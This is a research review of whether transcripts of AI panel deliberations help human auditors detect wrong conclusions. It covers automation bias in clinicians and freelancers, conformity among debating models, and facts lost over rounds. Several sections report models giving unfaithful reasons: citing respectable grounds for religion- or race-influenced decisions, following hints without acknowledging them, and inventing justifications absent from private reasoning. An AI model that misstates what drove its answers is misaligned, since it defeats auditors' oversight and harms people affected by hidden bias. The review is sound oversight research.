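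The agents in this experiment took turns in a conversation, which makes its format closer to a deliberation transcript. Its content is less similar, because an auditor has to judge whether a conclusion is correct. Its most useful finding for auditing is that dividing the same arguments among several speakers can make them more persuasive. In the Oxford ventilator panel, one model wrote the speeches of all six personas, so they contain no more independent evidence than six paragraphs from a single chatbot, but a reader could easily give them more weight.

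### Several answers from one model

Chat programs could also show several answers from the same model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested this with 19 people at a university. In separate rounds, each person saw one GPT-4 answer to a question, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted. Seeing ten answers made no significant difference to how much people trusted the system or how human they found it. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and it did not measure whether they accepted more right or wrong answers.

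In interviews, one participant said that if the model kept giving the same main answer, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another concluded from conflicting answers that the model had no idea what it was talking about, while a third thought that varied answers showed how much it knew.

One of the study's questions shows the danger of trusting an answer because it is repeated. In a riddle about three girls, Keira is the oldest child in her family, so she cannot have an elder brother. Yet eight of the ten GPT-4 answers began by naming her as the girl who had one. Two of those eight then contradicted themselves and reached the right answer, Clarissa. A reader who counted only the opening claims would have chosen Keira, but could have found the mistake by following the reasoning.

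A larger experiment suggests that visible disagreement can make people read more carefully. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. When the passages contradicted each other, people thought the AI was less capable but scored higher on questions about what they had read. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three.

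These results come from a single question, and understanding a passage is different from rejecting a false one. But they are consistent with the prediction tasks, where a small panel helped people and a larger one had no clear benefit. An auditor comparing two conflicting answers has one disagreement to resolve, and each further answer adds more text and more possible conflicts.

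## Why do people keep trusting a wrong AI answer while checking it?

In the experiments on panels, people had little to go on except the advice itself. An auditor with time and an internet connection can look things up, but in several experiments this often failed to expose a wrong answer, even when the people checking were doctors. All the readers in these experiments were human, and nearly all of them checked the work of a single AI, so the results show more about how auditors behave than about what a second or third model would add.

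### Missing an error and following one

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, notice and favour information that fits what one already believes. Automation bias can lead an auditor to believe the AI at the start, and confirmation bias can then lead them to search in a way that protects that belief.

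*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an auditor checking an AI's summary of a contract makes a commission error by accepting a wrong deadline, and an omission error by not noticing that the summary left out a penalty clause. A deliberation transcript could lead to either error, since an auditor may accept the panel's wrong conclusion or assume that anything the models didn't mention is fine.

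Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about medical AI, quotes Skitka and colleagues' (1999) argument that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think through all they have. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced the problem to how people divide their limited attention.

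The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about extra work fits the maze experiments, in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when checking was easier.

Omission errors are harder to study because nothing visible happens when a person makes one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* may contain an example. With AI support, radiologists spent an average of 13 seconds on each examination instead of 21. The share of cancers they flagged fell by 7%, and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose by 28%. They may have looked less carefully at images on which the AI had found nothing, or they may have become more reluctant to flag anything.

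### Twenty minutes of research

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, describes an experiment that closely resembles an auditor's usual situation. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Few of them were trained in these subjects.

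For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and stated their probabilities again. Next, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final judgment. The AI was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

Half of the participants also received guidance from GPT-4 as six questions to research. One Lojban item, for example, offered two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in a single verb, and the guidance was to look up both verbs.

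Participants with the guidance were 73% accurate and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups scored below the deference baseline of 75%, the accuracy of someone who accepted every AI answer and did no research. That person would get 36 questions right, while the average participant without guidance got about 35.5. The average participant without guidance must therefore have rejected about as many of the AI's right answers as they caught of its 12 errors.

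The guidance may even have done some harm. Among the first 67 people, those who received it were less accurate (72% versus 74%, *p* = 0.027), but there was no significant difference among the 39 in a second wave. People with and without guidance moved equally far towards the AI's wrong answers, but those with guidance moved less far towards its right ones. For the questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions in its guidance would help a non-expert find the right answer. This is unsurprising, since the same model had made the mistakes and written the guidance.

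Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after reading them, and more confident again after their research, including when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same rise in the second wave, even though those participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants did move less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

Another ten people, who were not randomly assigned, did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73% accuracy. With so few people, their true average could easily be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points, or about two questions, among people who saw the AI's answer without guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. We would expect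 this difference in spread if seeing the AI's answer pulled both good and bad researchers towards the AI's score.

### Finding nothing counts as confirmation

Participants' accounts suggest how research strengthened their belief in wrong answers. They often became more confident when they found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI. One wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI must be correct. Another said they did not understand the legal question and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right. A third checked each point in the guidance, found that it agreed with the AI, and took this as a sign that the answer was sound.

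This reasoning is not foolish, but it gives too much weight to a weak search. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of the AI's wrong answers and for none of its right ones. Someone who finds nothing should then raise their confidence in the AI from 75% to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%.

If the search would have exposed 90% of wrong answers, finding nothing would justify 97% confidence in the answer. But the reader usually doesn't know what share of wrong answers the search would have exposed, or what share a critic would have caught when it reports no errors.

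The same example shows why the rise in average confidence is a bad sign. When the AI is wrong, a careful reader would find a contradiction 30% of the time and drop to zero confidence. The other 70% of the time, their confidence would rise to 81%. The average would be about 57%, below the starting point of 75%. Research should therefore lower people's average confidence in wrong answers, even when most searches find no contradiction.

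Confirmation bias could explain why it rose instead, but the web pages participants found may also have been misleading or too difficult for them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that held the opposite belief before searching.

Radiology residents reported something similar when they reassessed mammograms with an AI's help. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. They often became more confident without seeing anything new in the image.

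People who caught errors in the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues usually had something more definite to work with. The 192 participants each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. They could question it freely but could not check its answers against outside sources. The AI alone scored 75%. People who only talked with it scored 69%, and people who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%.

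Each participant was given one question that the AI had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants (38%) got it right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about one in five of the AI's original errors, participants got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or both. Questioning a model this way fails if the model is consistently wrong, as does looking for contradictions within a single explanation.

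Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (*p* < 0.001), without a matching loss on the questions it got right. This is encouraging for transcripts that include dissent. But the researchers had not planned that analysis, and their planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. People who saw both sides also gave less accurate probabilities than people who saw no arguments, because the second group trusted the AI more and it was usually right.

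### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Wrong advice also misleads professionals, even though they know more than freelancers researching an unfamiliar subject. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

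| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The suggestions were also simulated, and their 30% error rate may not match a working product's. Even so, very experienced radiologists correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

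Training in how AI works does not seem to stop people from trusting wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical resources. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

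Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, accuracy on those cases probably fell by about twice as much. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

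Evidence attached to an AI's answer can add to the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an AI's answer with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer, then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

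| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| First answer right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to use the passages as a guide. On questions that three physicians had rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of them thought the passages supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But when the AI was wrong, apparent support usually led physicians to give up a correct answer, even though no passage could have established the AI's. Chanda and colleagues suggest that readers mistook a passage about the right disease or drug for proof of the specific answer.

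Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so finding the answer persuasive may have made them readier to see support for it in the passages, rather than the reverse. This would be consistent with confirmation bias. The figures on wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

The same data show how much the choice of denominator matters. Physicians gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 cases, which is 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, and cite earlier medical studies with rates of 6% to 11%. An auditor's error detection rate depends on what happens when the AI is wrong, so such rates may be less reassuring than they look.

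Two other trials from 2026 tested formats with some features of a transcript. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. Others saw either only GPT-4's diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the list made no significant difference.

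Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a bare diagnosis. But GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the format. Its first choice was right in 13 of the 20 cases with the list, 15 with the bare diagnosis and 16 with step-by-step reasoning. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions therefore come from a handful of wrong diagnoses, not all in the same cases. When the researchers compared only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

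*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested a system that produced a record more like a deliberation. Each of 70 American clinicians and an AI analysed cases separately, and the AI then wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI's analysis came first and 82% when theirs did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. After using the AI, clinicians who had gone first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

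The AI in the trial also agreed with clinicians more often when it could read their answers, although it was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases where the AI answered first, its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's 3% of the time. This rose to 48% when the clinician answered first. Auditors who type their own view into a prompt may likewise get it back as a second opinion. Almost all participants said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, but the trial did not measure how often they accepted wrong ones.

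### Where expertise helps

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice in several of these studies. In the mammogram experiment, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found an even sharper contrast among nine readers checking scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

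Even professionals can fail to improve on an AI that is better than they are at the task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

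Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Explanations, the AI's stated confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study on which the AI was equally accurate.

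| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Like the hotel-review readers, the freelancers in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues knew less than the AI whose work they were checking.

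Results varied widely around the average loss, and Recchia and colleagues note that the analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments predate today's chatbots.

A person can also improve on an AI's answers without being able to evaluate its arguments. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up right had sent fewer messages per question than those who ended up wrong, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

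The researchers think that many participants answered questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the AI is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. This simple strategy would score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%,

which beats the AI without any checking of its reasoning. The advantage disappears once the AI also knows everything the person knows. But people probably asked more about harder questions, which could explain much of the link between long conversations and wrong answers. The pattern also didn't appear on questions about long stories, where participants couldn't have known the answers in advance.

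Separate opinions may be useful for the same reason, if the person and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models. That result is about pooled opinions, though, and an auditor who has read the AI's answer no longer has a fully separate opinion to contribute.

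### What a transcript would have to change

To break this pattern, a transcript would have to show a contradiction to auditors who would not have found one themselves. The research guidance in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues left readers to find contradictions on their own. A specific objection, such as one naming an exception to a legal rule, would do part of that work for them.

If all the models share the error, none will object to it, and the auditor may take the lack of objections as confirmation, just as the freelancers did when their own searches found nothing. The danger could be greater with a panel, because several models will appear to have looked for a problem and found none.

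Auditors would also have to read the objection without already favouring the panel's conclusion. Hiding the conclusion may not be enough, since Recchia and colleagues point out that people can be biased by the answer they expect the AI to give. No one has tested whether a dissenting model's argument overcomes that bias during 20 minutes of open research.

Expertise affects what an auditor can do with an objection. A very experienced radiologist can look at the image again and decide whether a disputed shadow matters, but a beginner may have to choose between two confident descriptions of it, even though wrong advice misleads beginners most often.

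## Does the transcript record what decided the conclusion?

An auditor who looks up an objection is testing whether an argument is sound, not whether it influenced the models. A stated reason is faithful to the degree that it produced the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a simple test, which is to replace a statement in the reasoning with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that statement.

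An auditor needs only sound arguments to check a drug dose, but checking whether a lender's AI treats applicants equally also requires arguments that reflect how the AI decided, because it may give a respectable reason instead of the real one. The experiments below compare what models wrote with what changed their answers. They did not test human auditors, and most of the scoring relied on keyword searches or AI judges.

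### Respectable reasons for a biased decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on loan, job and university applications. They wrote two versions of each application that differed in one detail. If the detail had no influence, chance should flip the decision about equally often in each direction, so a lopsided count shows that the detail mattered. The researchers counted the influence as hidden if the models cited the detail in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

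In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One response described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the other described it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Either response could satisfy an auditor who saw only one version.

Across 2,500 pairs, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 93 extra approvals. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

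A panel may not expose such a bias, because its members can share it. In the hiring task, four of the seven models (GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4) accepted candidates 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more often when their names suggested they were Black, usually without citing race. Those four could agree on a candidate partly because of race without any of them writing that down.

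An unfaithful reason does not show that the answer is wrong, either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct, but the final reasoning step tended to be less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer.

### Hints that models follow without saying so

Researchers can measure faithfulness more directly by introducing a known influence on a model's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

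Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that had influenced them in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%). This is a concern for deliberations because every model can usually see what it said before. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

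These models write private reasoning before their visible answer, and a deliberation transcript may contain only the answer. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to that hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
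|---|---|
| Private reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of cases. This figure is uncertain because Young counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any the model would have given anyway, and because keywords such as "source" and "evaluation" can appear for other reasons. Many of the visible answers also gave no reasons. On one anatomy question, a model reasoned that A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key said C, and replied only "C".

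Invented reasons are more dangerous to an auditor than missing ones. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning supported one option, but its final answer was another that a hint had suggested. It justified that answer by saying that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form crusts on a catheter. This explanation appeared nowhere in its private reasoning. A doctor could check the physiology but would not learn from the answer that the hint had decided the choice.

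Private reasoning can mislead too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to follow a supplied source. For one type of source, Claude argued in 65.1% of its reasoning traces that the source was misinformation, then departed from it. That looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know the task was to follow the source, so a transcript should include the original instructions.

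### Why models change their answers in a discussion

When several models talk, they can influence each other in ways that their replies do not record. Zohny suggested that the log of the ventilator debate lets reviewers trace which arguments persuaded which personas. A log shows that a persona changed its vote after a speech, but the persona might have changed it anyway.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the other copies' answers, and after seeing those answers with their reasoning. Five copies and 1,040 questions give 5,200 cases.

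| What happened to the first answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when the copy reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Survived that, but gave way to another copy's bare answer | 960 | 18.5% |
| Gave way to another copy's answer only when the reasoning was visible | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

When the copies saw the full reasoning, they changed about 2,630 answers. Only 487 of those changes, fewer than one in five, are in the row for changes that depended on seeing the reasoning. The reasoning may have contributed to the others, but an auditor can't infer that from the change alone. The division is also noisy, because GPT-4o gave different answers to two identical requests 22.4% of the time on a set of science questions.

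Even when reasoning seemed to cause a change in the answer, it did not reliably improve the answer. Of those 487 changes, 146 corrected a mistake, 166 introduced one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Hao and colleagues also varied what accompanied a wrong answer, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to sway. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw the answer alone, 78.2% when the answer came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible false argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so the generic text made it less likely to adopt the wrong answer. Adding only a statement that the answer was correct raised Qwen3-Plus's rate from 23.4% to 37.8% but made almost no difference to GPT-4o's.

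Repetition can change a model's answer even without an argument or a speaker. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer into questions that six small models had answered correctly. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers when the lines had no named source and 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of expert professors. They abandoned only 10.3% when simply asked to double-check. Their explanations rarely mentioned the inserted lines. A long transcript repeats the same verdict across many speeches, which could change a model's answer without giving it any new evidence.

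Other influences depend on how the designer sets up the discussion. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members and 16.7% when the members belonged to the model's own group. Reasoning before answering reduced the 13.3% to 6.7% and largely removed the effect of group membership.

A decision rule can make the conclusion depend on speaking order. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which three models always spoke in the same order. Under one decision rule, the last speaker's final answer became the group's answer. When one model had read a false passage, that model's influence depended partly on its place in the order. An auditor would need to know the rule, because the transcript alone makes the answer look like a joint decision.

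A model's own first answer also influences its conclusion. Qian read the probabilities that two open models gave to each answer option during a debate. Before Qwen3.8-27B answered, it gave the option it later chose an average probability of 45.9%. Once its answer was in the record, the average rose to 93.0%. Qian attributes the rise to the act of stating an answer, not to anything in the debate.

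### Tracing a changed answer

Hao and colleagues' method is the most practical for an organisation, because it only requires running the same model again with parts of the discussion removed. Qian used a variation that replaced a peer's argument with neutral filler of about the same length. When both members were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier position 6.74 out of 7 after filler and 5.81 after the real argument. The argument weakened the model's endorsement of its earlier reasoning but seldom changed its answer.

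Qian also secretly instructed some members to oppose whatever they were replying to. Their partners then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of replies, compared with 25.7% in ordinary debates. Yet they changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. A heated exchange may therefore have had almost no effect on the conclusion that follows it.

Researchers can estimate influences statistically if they have many recorded discussions. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) predicts each agent's choice from its own first choice, the average of the other agents' previous choices and how far the discussion has progressed. This method can show that agents generally drift towards their peers, but not what caused a particular change.

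Reading a model's internal activity may reveal disagreement that does not appear in its text. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands requires first identifying the country as Spain. After a model answered correctly, three scripted peers all asserted a wrong answer that would have been correct for a different middle step. Depending on the model, 8% to 90% of the agents gave in.

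The researchers then checked whether the original middle step was among the 100 words that the agent's internal activity most strongly suggested as it gave its new answer. In agents that had given in, the step appeared more often than an unrelated control, by 85, 24, 22 and 3 percentage points in the four models. So some agents stated the majority's answer while still computing part of their own. One of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and 89% when it couldn't.

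Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a fact without believing it, and that a weak signal does not prove the model had abandoned the fact. Their method also needs access to a model's internals, which auditors of commercial systems rarely have.

### Facts that disappear along the way

Discussion can also remove the evidence that an auditor would need. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through three rounds of discussion about 710 personal moral disputes and 1,044 news topics. GPT-5 broke the background to each issue into at most 15 short facts and marked as critical those that could influence the yes-or-no answer to the central question. It then divided the facts into four partial sets with some overlap. Each agent received one set and an assigned position, and wrote an opening post that mentioned all its facts.

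After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts the agents' latest posts still expressed. Paraphrases counted, but partial mentions did not. The main measure was

retention = critical facts in at least one agent's latest post ÷ critical facts that the agents held at the start.

After three rounds, between about 22% and 73% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's latest post, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read each other's posts. (The maximum is 72.4% in the paper's text but 72.7% in its detailed results.) GPT-4.1 agents lost the most. On news topics, they lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all read each other's posts and 19.2% when they did not interact, so most of the loss came from the discussion.

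Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 60.5% to 84.8% of their facts, but this figure overstates the loss because it is based on dividing the facts an agent kept by all the facts it had ever held or now mentioned. An agent that kept all six of its facts and learned six more would score 50%, as if it had lost half. The labels are also uncertain, since human annotators agreed with GPT-5 about which facts were critical only about 77% of the time.

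The opening posts contained nearly all the facts, so an auditor who reads the whole transcript can often find a fact that is missing from the last round. The missing facts are a problem when the auditor reads only the end, or when another model writes a synthesis from the final posts. The facts that remained also tended to be more general, and an auditor usually needs the specific ones.

Agents can lose evidence during a discussion even if they continue to disagree. Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but preserved few additional facts. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical facts on news topics. Panels using only one of these models retained 56% on average, so mixing models may have helped little.

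In 59% to 76% of cases, the panel's final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's initial tendency shapes the conclusion. This tendency does seem to have an effect, since the agents were assigned their starting positions, but two unrelated yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time by chance. The discussion must also have mattered in many cases.

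### One objection from first answer to synthesis

In a hypothetical case, a charity asks three models whether to buy a solar-powered vaccine fridge for rural clinics. The manufacturer says the fridge stays cold for five days without sun.

| Stage | What remains of the objection |
|---|---|
| First answers | Model B opposes the purchase. Page 14 of the data sheet shows that the five-day test took place at 32°C, and the clinics reach 43°C. |
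| First round of discussion | Model A calls climate a fair concern but praises the fridge's record. Model B now supports the purchase if the fridge suits the climate. |
| Second round | All three models support the purchase. Model B mentions local conditions. |
| Analyst's notes | All agree on buying. A minor point is to consider local conditions. |
| Final synthesis | All three models recommend the purchase. |

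Nobody refuted the objection. Model B turned it from a fact into a condition, leaving out the page number and temperatures, and the condition was later dropped too. An auditor who receives only the synthesis sees unanimous support, while one who also receives the analyst's notes sees a vague concern with nothing to look up. Only the first answers cite page 14, where the auditor could check the objection. In a council like the one built by Wu and colleagues, the writer model could not restore what the analyst left out.

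The transcript also doesn't show why Model B dropped its objection, since Model A had offered no evidence about heat. The charity could ask Model B again, 20 times under each of Hao's three conditions. If Model B dropped its objection 3 times when it reconsidered alone, 13 times when it saw the other verdicts, and 14 times when it also saw their reasons, the most likely cause would be that it was outnumbered. The charity would then have good reason to discount the unanimity, but it still wouldn't know whether the fridge works at 43°C.

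### When unfaithful text is good enough

An auditor who can check the conclusion directly doesn't need to know what produced it. The temperature on page 14 is a fact about the fridge whether or not it influenced Model B's answer. An auditor can also check a citation, a calculation, a line of code or a contract clause without knowing what role it played. Even an argument that a model invented to justify its answer can contain a claim that someone can look up, as the explanation about catheters did.

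Written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies for this. A model that can't do a long calculation in one step has to write down the intermediate results, and an auditor can check them. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

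Contradictions can also expose unfaithful reasoning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models answered yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" They gave separate reasoning for each answer, and no hint had been planted. A reader who saw only one answer would notice nothing wrong, so the auditor has to ask both questions.

Transcripts alone are not enough to audit how a panel reached its conclusion. Such audits include checking for discrimination in hiring or lending, looking for a hidden preference such as favouring the developer's own products, and deciding whether the panel's agreement counts as independent evidence. To test for bias, an auditor can give the whole panel pairs of cases that differ in one detail and compare the conclusions. An effect as small as the 3.7 points in the loan experiment would show up only across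 hundreds or thousands of pairs, so no single transcript could reveal it.

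## Which ways of presenting AI analyses make people check better?

A transcript can contain a sound objection and still fail to help if the auditor never reaches it, or reaches it after making up their mind. Presentation can affect whether and when the auditor reads the objection. A designer can ask the auditor to answer before seeing the panel's work, hide the panel's verdict, shorten the text, or put evidence before argument. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but nearly always with a single AI. The readers below are human unless identified as AI.

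### Answering before seeing the AI

Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

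| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| People chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

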